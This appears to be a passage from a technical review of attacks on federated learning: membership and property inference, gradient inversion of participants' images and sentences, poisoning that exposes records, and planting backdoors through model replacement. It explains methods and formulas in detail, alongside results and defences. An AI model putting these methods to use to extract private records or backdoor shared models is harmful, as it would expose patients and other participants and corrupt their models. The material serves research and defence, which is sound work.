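To test the active version, Melis and colleagues again used two participants and a gender model. The attacker tried to detect one person, whose photographs appeared in only one batch and made up half of it. The AUC rose as the attacker gave the property more weight. With a weight of 0.7 on the property, photographs of the person also formed a tighter group in the last layer's features than under the passive attack. (In describing this experiment, the paper uses α for the weight on the property, the reverse of its use in the formula.) The test covered one person and one honest participant, so it supports the mechanism but is little evidence of how much an attacker would gain in other settings.

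*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes two later attacks with the same aim. In one, the attacker changes the labels in their own data to distort the boundary between the shared model's classes, which forces the other participants to reveal more about the property. In the other, the attacker poisons the data to create a correlation between the label and the property, so that even a nearly optimal training method leaks the property.

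### Why the property test weakens in larger groups

With more participants, the attacker sees only the sum of the others' updates, and the target's update makes up less of that sum. Melis and colleagues measured the effect in groups of 4 to 30, using only the passive attack. Only the attacker and the target had data with the property. For images, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants but fell beyond that. For reviews of restaurants and other businesses, where the attacker looked for texts by a particular reviewer, the AUC stayed high for many reviewers even with 30 participants. These reviewers probably used unusual combinations of words that remained recognisable in the sum.

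In those tests, participants sent an update after every batch, which gives the attacker much more detail than federated averaging does. Melis and colleagues also tried federated averaging with three and five participants, where the person the attack was looking for appeared in 80% of one honest participant's photographs. The attack detected two people but missed two others, including the person from the active experiment. Making the model separate that person's photographs might have helped here too, but they didn't try the active attack with more than two participants.

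An attacker that correctly detects a property may still not learn whose data have it. With two participants, the only candidate is the other one. In a larger group, the attacker can't tell whether the matching records belong to one participant or several. It needs outside information to work out whose they are, such as who joined recently or which participant knows the person in the photographs. Raj and colleagues list finding the owner of a known training record as a separate kind of attack, called source inference.

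### Raising the loss on a chosen record

Membership inference can be simple when a text model's updates reveal which words were in the training batch. The attacker checks whether those words include every word of the text it is looking for. Melis and colleagues found that this test never missed a text that was present, but it raised more false alarms as batches grew. On reviews of health services, 92% of its positive results were correct with batches of 32 texts, and 62% with batches of 512.

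A more general test provokes a reaction. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, have the attacker reverse the usual training step for the chosen record x:

W ← W + γ × (gradient of the loss on x)

W stands for the model's parameters and γ for the strength of the push. The attacker adds the gradient instead of subtracting it as in ordinary training, which makes the model worse at the record x, and uploads the result. If an honest participant holds the record, its next round of training sharply reduces the error. If nobody holds it, no one's training specifically corrects the error, and the gradient on x keeps growing as the attacker repeats the push. The attacker can compute the loss and gradient on x for each broadcast model, and uses a neural network it has trained to judge from them whether someone has been reducing the loss.

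Nasr and colleagues ran the test with four participants on three datasets. CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, Texas100 contains hospital discharge records, and Purchase100 contains customers' shopping histories. Half of the records they tested were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy for a participant and for the server.

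| Data and model | Participant, passive | Participant, raised loss | Server, passive | Server, raised loss | Server, raised loss and isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| Texas100 | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Purchase100 | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 82.5% |

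The server does better because it sees each participant's update separately. It can also isolate a participant by withholding the others' contributions, which leaves more traces of that participant's own data in its model. Adding noise to the updates does not easily protect against a dishonest server. According to *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025), stopping the server's active membership tests takes so much noise that the model performs worse.

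For a participant, raising the loss added only 3 to 4.5 percentage points to the attack's accuracy. Nasr and colleagues tested the active attack on 100 records from the training data and 100 others, and with so few records, chance can easily move an accuracy of 75% by three points. They also report two accuracies for the passive attack on AlexNet with four participants, 73.1% and 76.7%, a difference about as large as the gain. Still, raising the loss improved accuracy in all four comparisons for the participant and all four for the server, so the effect is probably real, if small.

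The attacker also knew the exact record it was asking about and thousands of other records in the training data, which it used to train its judging network. On Texas100 it knew 4,000, half of one participant's dataset. A hospital would rarely know this about another hospital's patients. However, knowing these records may matter less than it seems. On finished models trained in one place, Nasr and colleagues also tried a version that sorts records into two groups without any known members. It reached 66.3% on Texas100, compared with 68.3% when the attacker had known members.

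### A larger gain in newer tests

A more recent comparison found a much larger effect. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, tested several membership attacks with ten participants, one of them malicious. Their passive attacker counts a record as a member if the shared model classifies it correctly. Their version of the raised-loss attack reads the model in the same way, so the difference between the two shows what the push adds. They also introduced an attack that trains on the chosen records with wrong labels. If the model nevertheless keeps classifying a record correctly, someone else is probably training on it with the right label. These are the accuracies under plain federated averaging, with similar data for all participants:

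| Dataset | Passive | Raised loss | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 64.3% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 72.7% | 91.3% |
| STL10 (photographs) | 61.7% | 80.7% | 90.0% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63.0% | 82.3% | 93.3% |

Here, raising the loss added 15 to 19 points. On Texas100, the passive attacks in the two papers were about equally accurate, but raising the loss added 18 points in one and 4 in the other. Mo and colleagues may simply have raised it more aggressively. Their scoring is also more generous, because they report each attack's accuracy in its best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify without already knowing the answers. On CIFAR-10, the gain shrank from 15 points to 4 when participants' data differed in their mix of classes.

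The attacker in the wrong-label tests had another advantage, because it could see every honest participant's update when designing its own, which ordinary participants can't do. In a more realistic test on Texas100, the attacker saw only the updates of the participants it controlled, but it controlled 10 out of 50. The wrong-label attack then reached 84.3%, the raised-loss attack 77.3% and the passive attack 58.7%.

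Both papers found that membership tests become less accurate as the group grows. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with AlexNet, a passive participant was right 89.0% of the time in a group of two and 67.2% in a group of five. Mo and colleagues saw a single active attacker's accuracy fall as the group grew from 8 to 30. Averaging shrinks both the attacker's change to the shared model and the correction from the participant who holds the record. The attacker can scale up its own update to compensate, but it has less control over the correction. A larger error on the record strengthens the correction only up to a point, because in a standard classifier the gradient at each output is at most 1 in size.

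A server that participants trust might catch some attackers who tamper with the model. In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026), the server sends every participant a small secret batch and asks for a fingerprint of the gradient it produces. A participant that computes the fingerprint on an altered model gives the wrong answer. In tests with up to 50 participants, the check caught every instance of two active attacks and accused no honest participant. But an attacker can pass the check by using an unaltered copy of the model to answer and tampering with another copy. Passive attackers don't alter the model, so the fingerprint doesn't expose them, and the extra time their analysis takes proved an unreliable sign of an attack.

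### Mislabelled copies and the influence of one record

Wrong labels expose a record because they create a large difference between the model trained with the victim's copy and the model trained without it, and the attacker needs that difference. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Truth Serum* that adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help the attacker, because the model would then memorise the record very well whether or not anyone else had trained on it.

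They illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the k most similar training records. Suppose k = 3 and the victim's record has the correct label "ship". The attacker adds one exact copy labelled "ship", another labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy also labelled "truck". If the victim's record is in the training data, the three closest records are that record and its two exact copies, so "ship" wins by two to one. If it isn't, the altered copy is the third closest, and "truck" wins by two to one. Querying the classifier once with the record therefore reveals with certainty whether it is in the training data.

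The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but adding mislabelled copies of an ordinary record still makes its correct label an exception, which the model learns only if the correctly labelled record is in the training data. In one example, a model gave the correct class for a picture of a ship a probability above 99.9% whether or not the picture was in the training data. After Tramèr and colleagues added 16 mislabelled copies, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture was in the data and at most 2.4% if it wasn't, so any value above 2.4% showed that the picture was in the data.

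Across 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, adding eight mislabelled copies of each raised the share of members that the attack detected from 7% to 59%, with at most one non-member in a thousand wrongly flagged. The records that had been safest lost the most privacy. For the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. All copies of an image need the same wrong label, because if the labels differ, the model spreads its predictions over many classes and the victim's record makes little difference.

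The attacker has to know the image in advance, but only approximately. When it had only a similar-looking image, the detection rate fell by less than a factor of 1.6. The attack also doesn't need much computing power. The main version compares the target with 128 models trained for the purpose, but with 16 copies, a simple threshold on the model's confidence still identified 43% of members at the same false-positive rate.

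Training in these experiments is centralized. The attacker adds its data once and afterwards only queries the finished model. A participant in federated learning can also read the parameters after every round and repeat the poisoning, but averaging may dilute its mislabelled copies. In the test by Tramèr and colleagues that is closest to federated learning, two parties had 12,500 images each. The malicious party gave all its images the same label, to expose as many of the other's images as possible. This raised the detection rate from 9% to 16%, at one false positive per thousand non-members. The gain is far smaller than when the attacker targets chosen images, but it applies to the other party's whole dataset. Cryptography that hides the two datasets during training doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses bad inputs.

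### Why average accuracy can mislead

Tramèr and colleagues measure detection at a very low rate of false accusations because an attack's average accuracy can make it look better than it is. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 patients, ten of whom are in the training data. An attack with an accuracy of 76.7%, the best result that Nasr and colleagues report for a participant in a group of four, would flag about eight of the ten if it were equally accurate for members and non-members. It would also flag about 231 of the other 990, so only about one accusation in thirty would be right, and the attacker would learn very little about any particular patient. An attack that finds 59% of members and wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand would flag about six of the ten and probably one other patient, so the attacker could be fairly sure about each patient flagged.

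The federated results of Nasr and colleagues and of Mo and colleagues are accuracies on a roughly even mix of members and non-members, or similar averages. They show that the shared model leaks membership information, but not how often an attacker could confidently identify a patient as a member. Tramèr and colleagues report that, without poisoning, simple attacks that apply the same threshold to every record do no better than chance when false positives must be rare.

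Record-level differential privacy limits membership inference even when the data are poisoned, but it can make the model much less accurate. On Texas100, Kuehne-Schlinkert found that the noise either reduced accuracy moderately and left some leakage, or stopped the membership test and reduced accuracy by about thirty percentage points.

### Membership and memorisation in language models

Membership tests have worked less well on language models. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large evaluation of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, which found the tests only slightly better than guessing in most cases. Federated training can make the tests harder still, because participants often freeze most of a large model and train only a small set of added parameters. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026)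 notes that their updates then give an attacker less information.

Poisoning can nevertheless help an attacker extract a particular secret from a language model. Tramèr and colleagues inserted random six-digit numbers into text from Wikipedia and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker, who knew the words before the number, added those words to the training data 64 times, each time followed by zeros. This made the model very confident in a wrong continuation. As with mislabelled images, the true number then stood out more when the attacker compared the model's scores for all possible numbers. The typical number of guesses needed fell to between a third and a quarter of what it was without poisoning. If the attacker could also choose the words before the secret, and made them unusual, the median fell from 9,018 guesses to 230.

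Some recent attacks on jointly trained language models don't need poisoning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, had five participants fine-tune models on Chinese legal documents. The attacker took phrases that came before names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents and prompted the shared model with them. The model's outputs included up to 56.6% of the personal details that occurred only in the victim's data. The figure counts a detail as recovered if any of the many outputs begins with it, and some common names are bound to come up by chance. The attacker has no list to check the outputs against, so it can't easily tell real details from invented ones, and it doesn't know which participant the real ones came from.

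A participant can learn more by comparing successive broadcasts, as Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* Four participants fine-tuned Llama models on company emails from the Enron collection. In one test, the attacker had the first 80% of an email and asked the model for the rest. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the completion was almost identical to the original for 0.4% of emails in the first ten rounds and 1.5% in the last ten. Some of these matches may be standard signatures, which a model could complete without having seen the email. The attacker then gave extra weight to words that had become more likely since the previous broadcast, a sign that someone had just trained on them. This increased the measured leakage by up to 21.4% for the same model, although the attacker had not altered it.

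## Reconstructing others' data by slowing the shared model's training

An attacker that wants another participant's photographs or messages, not just a yes-or-no answer about them, has to reconstruct them from the updates. Gradient inversion does this by searching for data that would have produced the observed updates. Most versions assume that the attacker is the server, which receives each participant's update separately. A participant sees only the sum of the others' updates, but it can change the model that the others use to compute them. Two research groups have designed attacks that use this ability. One keeps the whole model from learning, while the other waits until the model is nearly trained and then makes it fail on a single class.

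### From a gradient back to a record

In the simplest case, the attacker can calculate the record directly. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, start from a unit in the first layer that outputs max(0, w·x + b). Here x is the record, written as a list of numbers, w is the unit's weights, and b is its bias, a number added to the weighted sum. If the unit is active, the gradient for the weights is the error reaching the unit multiplied by x, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. Dividing one by the other gives the record exactly:

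x = (gradient for the weights) / (gradient for the bias)

Suppose the record is (3, 5) and the error is 0.2. The gradient is (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second returns (3, 5). Now add a second record, (1, 1), with the same error. The gradients sum to (0.8, 1.2) and 0.4, and the division returns (2, 3), the average of the two records. Separating mixed records is the main difficulty in gradient inversion, and it grows with each record and participant added to the sum.

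For most networks, the attacker has to search for the training image. It starts with random noise, computes the gradient that this noise would produce on the shared model, and adjusts the pixels until the gradient resembles the observed one. It usually also penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which are less common in real photographs than in noise. The search works well for a single image. According to the survey *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), attackers that only observe generally struggle with larger batches and larger images, which makes aggregation a natural defence against them.

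### Why a poorly trained model's updates reveal more

Records that the model predicts badly have the largest effect on an update. If the error is 0.5, for example, the record (3, 5) adds 1.5 and 2.5 to the gradient for the two weights. Once the error has fallen to 0.001, the same record adds only 0.003 and 0.005.

The small contribution isn't enough because the attacker can't reproduce the rest of the update exactly. When an update combines several local steps, for example, the attacker doesn't know which records went into each step. If these errors are about 0.01 in each number, they hide the small contribution completely but barely affect the larger one.

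Normal training therefore gives some protection, because the errors shrink as the model improves. An attacker who prevents this improvement keeps the errors large and gets more rounds to observe them. But a model that has learned nothing makes large errors on everyone's records, so slowing the training makes each contribution bigger without separating it from the others.

### A participant that spoils the training

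*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin, Wong and Dai) describes a "maliciously curious" client that takes this approach. The client sends updates taken from attacks usually meant to wreck a model, then applies gradient inversion to the broadcasts that follow.

Yue and colleagues support the idea with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the reconstruction error, the difference between the reconstructed data and the real data. Under the theorem's assumptions, the error can't exceed this limit, but it doesn't have to fall when the limit does. If spoiling the training lowers the limit from 10 to 5, for example, the actual error could stay at 3 or even rise from 2 to 4. Only experiments can show whether the disruption itself helps the attacker.

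In the experiments, ten participants trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each participant took five local steps per round with batches of 100 images. This setting is harder than the ones many attacks assume. If one of the ten is the attacker and each step uses a new batch, the attacker has to invert a sum that covers 4,500 images.

MNIST is also an easy target because images of the same digit look so much alike. A low error can mean that the attacker has recovered only a typical image of the class, as in the GAN attack.

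The shared model reached an accuracy of 81.4% on MNIST with a passive attacker, but only 48.1% with the most disruptive one. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 46.7%.

### Would anyone notice?

On a task as familiar as digit recognition, a server with even a small set of test images would see at once that a model with 48% accuracy had gone wrong. Federated averaging normally reaches about 99% on this task, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests. Even the 81.4% with a passive attacker is low.

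The slowdown is less obvious in a new project, where nobody knows how accurate the model should be. Five hospitals with different scanners and patients might well blame a poor model on those differences. Secure aggregation would also hide whose updates are holding the model back. Low accuracy is normal in the first rounds of training, so an attacker that spoils only those rounds would be harder to notice than one that keeps going. How much data it could reconstruct in that time depends on how many rounds it needs.

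Participants who get nothing useful from the joint model will eventually investigate or leave. This limits how long the attack can last, but it doesn't help anyone whose records the attacker has already reconstructed. Watching for a drop in accuracy is therefore a much weaker defence against a privacy attack than against sabotage, where the group can discard the damaged model and start again.

### When a defence improves the reconstruction

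Yue and colleagues also tested defences for the server and for participants. The server can use robust aggregation, which limits the effect of updates that look unusual, and participants can add noise to their own updates. Both may fail against this attacker. A defence used in the wrong way improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15% compared with the baseline.

Noise slows learning, and so does a rule that discards honest updates because they come from unusual data. Both defences therefore help the attacker by keeping the errors large. Robust aggregation can also help when it discards most of the updates in a round, because the broadcast then reflects fewer participants and records, leaving the attacker less to separate.

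Noise protects a record when the noise is large compared with the record's contribution to the update. A fixed amount of noise can't ensure this if the attacker influences the model, because a record contributes more when the model does badly on it. In the example above, noise of about 0.1 in each number would hide a record that adds 0.003 and 0.005, but not one that adds 1.5 and 2.5.

Differential privacy deals with this by clipping every record's gradient to a fixed maximum length before adding the noise. No starting model can then make a record contribute more than that maximum, so participants can scale the noise to it, whatever the attacker does to the model. The result that noise can increase leakage is therefore a warning about noise that participants choose without such a calculation, or in amounts too small to matter, and doesn't contradict the guarantee of differential privacy.

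Another approach is to change what participants send. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits each participant's model in two. The part that makes the final classification stays with the participant. A separate network generates the other part's parameters from a private list of numbers, and participants share only this network. An attacker then lacks both the classifying part and the private list, which it would need to compute how a guessed image affects the update. The paper reports strong protection with accuracy close to that of federated averaging.

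### Making one class stand out

Almost two years before Yue and colleagues presented their attacker as a new kind of threat, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described a very similar one in *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning*. Their attacker was also a participant who submitted harmful updates to reconstruct others' images from the shared model. They called their attack the first of its kind that could recover another participant's record from a large batch, and by 2024 Shi and colleagues had listed it in their survey under malicious clients. The newer parts of Yue and colleagues' 2025 work are the general disruption of training and the finding that defences can make the leak worse.

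The attack by Wei and colleagues is designed to separate one record from the rest, which general disruption does not do. In the earlier example, the records (3, 5) and (1, 1) gave the useless average (2, 3) when their errors were equal. If the attacker raises the first error to 0.9 while the second falls to 0.01, the sums become (2.71, 4.51) and 0.91. Dividing them gives about (2.98, 4.96), which is very close to the first record because the second now contributes very little.

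To get there, the attacker needs a model that is good at everything except the class it is interested in. The method has three steps, which the group set out more fully in a later version, *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025):

1. The attacker waits until the shared model is nearly trained, so that most records cause little error. It then trains its own copy to do badly on the target class and uses its other data to repair the damage to the remaining classes.
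2. It submits updates that move the shared model towards this copy. To get past robust aggregation, it mixes the harmful change with an honest gradient and adjusts the proportions until the result lies close to the previous round's combined update.
3. It runs gradient inversion on every broadcast that follows. It can't tell in advance which rounds include a record from the target class, so it has to try them all.

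If the attacker has no examples of the target class, it first produces some by using model inversion on the shared model. These images are blurred and noisy, but good enough to train the model to misclassify that class.

Wei and colleagues tested groups of 10 to 50 participants, about a fifth of them malicious, with batches of 8 to 32 images. They measured success by structural similarity, which is 1 for two identical images. In one example with ten participants and batches of 32 small colour photographs, the reconstructions scored between 0.22 and 0.47, depending on what the attacker knew about the data. Three earlier attacks scored 0.006 or less and returned only noise. They report that similarity stayed above 0.2 in all settings with robust aggregation, but several of their printed examples score lower, including one at 0.12. At that level, a viewer may recognise what kind of object the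 picture shows but would not mistake it for the original.

The attack costs much less accuracy than general disruption. These are the results on test images under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Attacker knows all classes | Attacker knows the target class and some others | Attacker lacks the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 70.8% | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 51.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
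| CalTech256 | 68.4% | 68.8% | 66.3% | 66.4% |

An attacker with good data on all classes slightly improved the model. The other two attackers did more damage than the attack requires. They lowered accuracy by five to eight percentage points, although failing completely on one of CIFAR-100's 100 equally large classes lowers it by at most one. Some robust rules also made the attack more visible. With the attacker that knew all classes, accuracy on CalTech256 dropped from 68.1% to 46.6% under one rule and from 68.6% to 59.0% under another.

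A server that tests each class separately has a better chance of noticing the attack, because the model should misclassify almost every image of the target class. But the server needs test images of that class, and it can't tell from the overall accuracy which class to check.

Both approaches require the wanted record to cause a large error. Yue and colleagues' attacker accepts large errors on the other records too and can in principle target any record, while Wei and colleagues restrict the attack to one class and need the other errors to be small. Wei and colleagues' approach makes more sense for a participant that wants one recognisable image from a large sum, and it is also harder to detect.

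In most of their tests, Wei and colleagues put only one record of the target class in each sum. When they included two or four, the reconstructed images mixed features from different records. The images also got worse with larger batches, with more participants, and when the target class was concentrated among a few participants. A hospital that treats many patients with the target disease would contribute dozens of similar scans in the same round, so the attacker would probably get a blend of them. The 2023 version also assumes that participants send one gradient per round, which is easier to invert than the result of many local steps.

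### Private sentences from one averaged update

For a long time, text was harder to reconstruct than images, because an attacker can move a pixel gradually closer to the right shade, but a word is either right or wrong. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* that a participant, rather than the server, could recover other participants' sentences word for word. Although the attacker is described as malicious in the abstract, it trains honestly and doesn't disturb the training. It compares two successive broadcasts of the shared model and subtracts its own contribution from the difference.

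The attack works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. It repeats four steps on the same update:

1. The attacker lists the tokens in the others' texts. In many models, the non-zero entries of the gradient at the input reveal them, just as they reveal the words in simpler text models.
2. It builds possible sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. The gradient at the model's output indicates which token followed a given beginning, and the model itself indicates which continuations are plausible.
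3. It computes the gradient that each candidate sentence would have produced and checks whether the update contains it. The same scaling factor has to fit at least three of the sentence's tokens, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the update and starts again with what remains.

The last step avoids the problem of mixed records because each sentence the attacker identifies makes the remaining sum simpler. In the main test, four other participants each fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 film reviews of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 reviews, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false recoveries.

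Knowing which reconstructed records are correct is nearly as important to an attacker as recovering them. An attack that recovers a tenth of the records is far more dangerous if the attacker knows which ones they are. Diana and colleagues point out that most attackers can't tell which of their reconstructions are correct. People can often judge by eye whether a photograph or a sentence is plausible, but a wrong row in a table of incomes looks just like a right one.

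The results depend strongly on how much text goes into the sum. This table gives the number of texts that Shrikanth and colleagues recovered exactly with Pythia-160M:

| Others' texts in the update | Film reviews | Enron emails | Medical articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 texts | 100 (78%) | 123 (96%) | 117 (91%) |
| 512 texts | 42 (8%) | 48 (9%) | 76 (15%) |

The number of participants made little difference when the total amount of text was the same. With 512 film reviews of up to 8 tokens, the attacker recovered 43% when the texts came from many participants with small batches, and 41% when they came from four participants with large ones. A larger group therefore protects its members mainly by adding more text.

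Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any of these tests. That comparison is slightly unfair, since at least one of them is designed in a way that prevents it from recovering a sentence's last token, so it scores zero even if it recovers every other token. The new attack also did better in almost all settings on measures that count partial matches.

The recovered emails included names, phone numbers and a street address. Like other attacks on the sum, this one doesn't reveal which participant a text came from, though a signature in the text may.

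### How far reconstruction reaches in practice

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning (2026)* describes how gradient inversion has spread from single images to large batches, leaks that build up over several rounds, and language models. The strongest results tend to come from attackers with more power than a participant has. A server that sends out specially designed parameters has recovered up to 1,024 photographs from one batch in ten rounds, according to Diana and colleagues, whereas reconstructions by servers that only observe get much worse beyond batches of 256. *TIGER (2026)*, which reconstructs text as an observing server, notes that participants may be able to detect a manipulated model if they can audit it.

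Claims about reconstruction have depended on favourable conditions before. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning (2021)* found that a leading attack on images implicitly made two strong assumptions. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning (2026)* presents an attack that also removes recovered records one after another. It leaves to future work both federated averaging and networks whose first layer is convolutional, as in most image models.

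The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues has fewer such restrictions, but it is fully effective only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two parts of each layer work side by side instead of one after the other. On GPT-2, which isn't built this way, a reduced version recovered 38 texts across all the tests, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32. Longer texts also weaken the attack. With up to 48 tokens per email, the attacker recovered everything in a small group, but at 96 tokens recovery dropped sharply and a third of the accepted texts were wrong.

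The attack also requires the participants to train the whole model. If they train only a small set of added parameters, the attacker doesn't receive the gradients that it uses to list the tokens and check the sentences.

Clipping had no effect on the attack, because it shrinks all parts of an update by the same factor and the attacker looks for patterns that survive rescaling. Changing the number of local steps and the learning rate also made no difference in any of 20 combinations. Random noise reduced the number of texts recovered exactly from 100 to zero at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Noise works here because the check in step 3 requires a nearly perfect match. An attacker who accepted approximate matches might tolerate more noise but recover more false sentences. Recovery also fell to zero when the server used Adam, a common training method that rescales each parameter's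 change separately. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that a version of the attack adapted to Adam might still succeed.

The groups most at risk are therefore small ones that fine-tune a whole language model on short texts, combine their updates by plain averaging and add no noise. An attacker in such a group needs one graphics processor and, for 64 texts, less than 20 minutes. Five clinics that each train on 30 short notes per round could form such a group. If each clinic instead trained on 2,000 notes per round, the sum would include 8,000 notes from the other four, about sixteen times the amount at which recovery fell to between 8% and 15%. Training on phones, with hundreds or thousands of devices in each round, is usually even harder to attack.

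## Planting a backdoor in everyone's model with one submission

Besides learning about other participants' data, as in the attacks described so far, a participant can use the shared model to control what the others' models do. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in which a model gives the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs, called triggers, but works normally on all others. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model with a single submission. The server then sends the backdoored model to everyone in its next broadcast. Later researchers have mostly argued about how many attackers a real system would face and how easily its server could stop them.

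### Getting a model through the average

The attacker starts from the shared model G(t) and trains a model X that is just as good at the shared task but also contains the backdoor. To make X classify green cars as birds, for example, the attacker trains it on a mix of green car photographs labelled "bird" and correctly labelled photographs. The hard part is making the backdoor survive when X is averaged with the other participants' models.

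Suppose the attacker submits X. The server multiplies the update, X − G(t), by η/n before adding it to the shared model. With 100 participants and η = 1, the shared model moves a hundredth of the way towards X, and the honest participants' training soon erases this small change. This is ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker alters its training data but otherwise follows the protocol. It worked against systems like Shokri and Shmatikov's from 2015, where the server applies each participant's changes directly to the shared parameters. To succeed against federated averaging, the attacker would have to take part very often.

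Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their alternative model replacement. The attacker works backwards from the result it wants. If the next shared model is to be X, the averaging formula becomes

X = G(t) + (η/n) × [(L_A − G(t)) + sum of the others' updates]

where L_A is the model that the attacker submits. Solving for L_A gives

L_A = (n/η)(X − G(t)) + G(t) − sum of the others' updates

The attacker doesn't know the last term. But near the end of training, the honest updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each participant's data, point in different directions and roughly cancel. The attacker can then leave them out and submit

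L_A ≈ (n/η)(X − G(t)) + G(t)

Multiplying by n/η undoes the server's division in advance.

In the earlier example with four participants and one parameter, the shared value had settled at 2, and the fourth participant wanted to move it to 10. Here n/η is 4, so the formula gives a submitted value of 4 × (10 − 2) + 2 = 34, which is the same update of +32 as before. The honest updates cancel when the shared value is 2, so the new value is exactly 10. At the start of training, with the shared value at 0, the attacker would have submitted 40. The honest updates would have been 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which don't cancel, so the new value would have been 10.75. Errors like this in millions of parameters could spoil a backdoor, so the attack works best when the model is nearly trained.

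The factor n/η was 100 in both of the main experiments. In the first, the server picked 10 of 100 participants each round and used η = 1. The second had about 80,000 participants and used η = 800. The weight that the server gives to one update is therefore what matters, not the size of the population. In a group of five hospitals that fully adopts the average each round, the factor would be only 5.

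The attacker doesn't have to get the factor exactly right. On the word-prediction task, factors below 100 still produced high backdoor accuracy, and factors above 100 didn't ruin the model. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so even an update a hundred times its natural length can be hard to spot. An attacker can also make its submission resemble an honest one.

### Birds, green cars and restaurant recommendations

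In the first experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs unevenly among 100 participants. The attacker tried to make the model classify three kinds of car as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Only the attacker had training images with these features. In the second experiment, they treated 83,293 Reddit users, with about 247 posts each, as participants and trained a model to predict the next word. The server picked 100 users per round. One of the attacker's aims was to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

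After a single submission, the shared model gave the attacker's chosen output almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on the main task didn't change. An attacker who only poisoned its data for one round failed to introduce the backdoor at all.

For each image backdoor, the researchers measured success on 1,000 test images, all made by rotating and cropping three held-out photographs. That is enough to show that the backdoor was in place, but not that the model would mistake most new green cars for birds.

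They also measured what happens when the attacker controls several participants and waits for the server to pick them, averaging the backdoor's accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, eight attackers among 80,000 participants reached a mean accuracy of 50%, which is high for word prediction, where accuracy generally doesn't exceed about 20%. To match this, data poisoning would need 400 attackers according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

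The 50% probably understates how well the backdoor worked once an attacker had taken part. With eight attackers among 80,000 users and 100 users per round, the server picks an attacker about once in 100 rounds on average. The mean therefore includes rounds before any attacker had taken part, when the backdoor worked far less often.

One submission can also carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained for ten trigger sentences at once, the shared model reached at least 90% accuracy on each, and its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point.

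### Why some backdoors fade and others last

In the example with four participants, the jump to 10 faded with the first loss function because everyone's data pulled the value back. It lasted with the second, max(0, c − w), because no participant's data pulled it back. A backdoor can last for the same reason. Honest participants without examples of the trigger compute no error on it, so their training has no particular tendency to remove the backdoor.

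The experiments fit this explanation. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one for green cars, probably because green cars look more like the other cars in the honest participants' data. On Reddit, the attack faded faster when the trigger phrase was common or the attacker's chosen ending was rare. The backdoor that completes "like driving" with "Jeep" has both weaknesses but still worked for more than 20 rounds. An unusual phrase with a common ending lasted longer. In the Reddit model, 94% of the parameters belong to individual words, and participants update only the parameters of words that occur in their own posts. Few participants therefore change the parameters that hold the backdoor when its trigger words are rare.

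Backdoors that the attacker planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, because the honest participants were all learning the same common patterns and their large combined updates overwrote the backdoors. Those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

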